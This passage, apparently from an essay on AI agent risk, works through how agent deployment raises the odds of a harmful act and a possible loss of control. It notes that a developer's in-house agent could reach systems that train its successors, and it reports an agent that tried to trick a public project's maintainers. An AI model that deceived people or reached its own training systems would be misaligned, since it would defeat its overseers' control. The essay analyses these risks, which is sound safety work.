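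The risk to everyone, however, depends on all the ways people use the model. Suppose 1,000 companies have it, and 999 use it only for advice. The last one runs it as an agent for a million unchecked actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful act is 63%. If all 1,000 companies ran it this way, there would be about 1,000 harmful acts on average. The 999 prevent nearly all of these by using the model only for advice, which is a large benefit if the harm is a lost database. But if a single harmful act could cause a loss of control that affected everyone, the 999 would still face a 63% chance of at least one such act.

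A developer could also sell a model only as an assistant but run it as an agent in its own research, where the model might be able to access the systems used to train its successors.

Getting access, however, is harder than building a scaffold. A programmer who puts a chat assistant in a loop gets an agent that can use the programmer's files and accounts, but not one that can run a power station. The station's operators would have to let the agent in, or it would have to break in or trick someone, as AISI's agent tried to trick the maintainers of a public project. Even once it is very easy to turn an assistant into an agent, operators who use AI only for advice and keep other people's agents out therefore retain some protection, which matters most where an agent could do the most damage.
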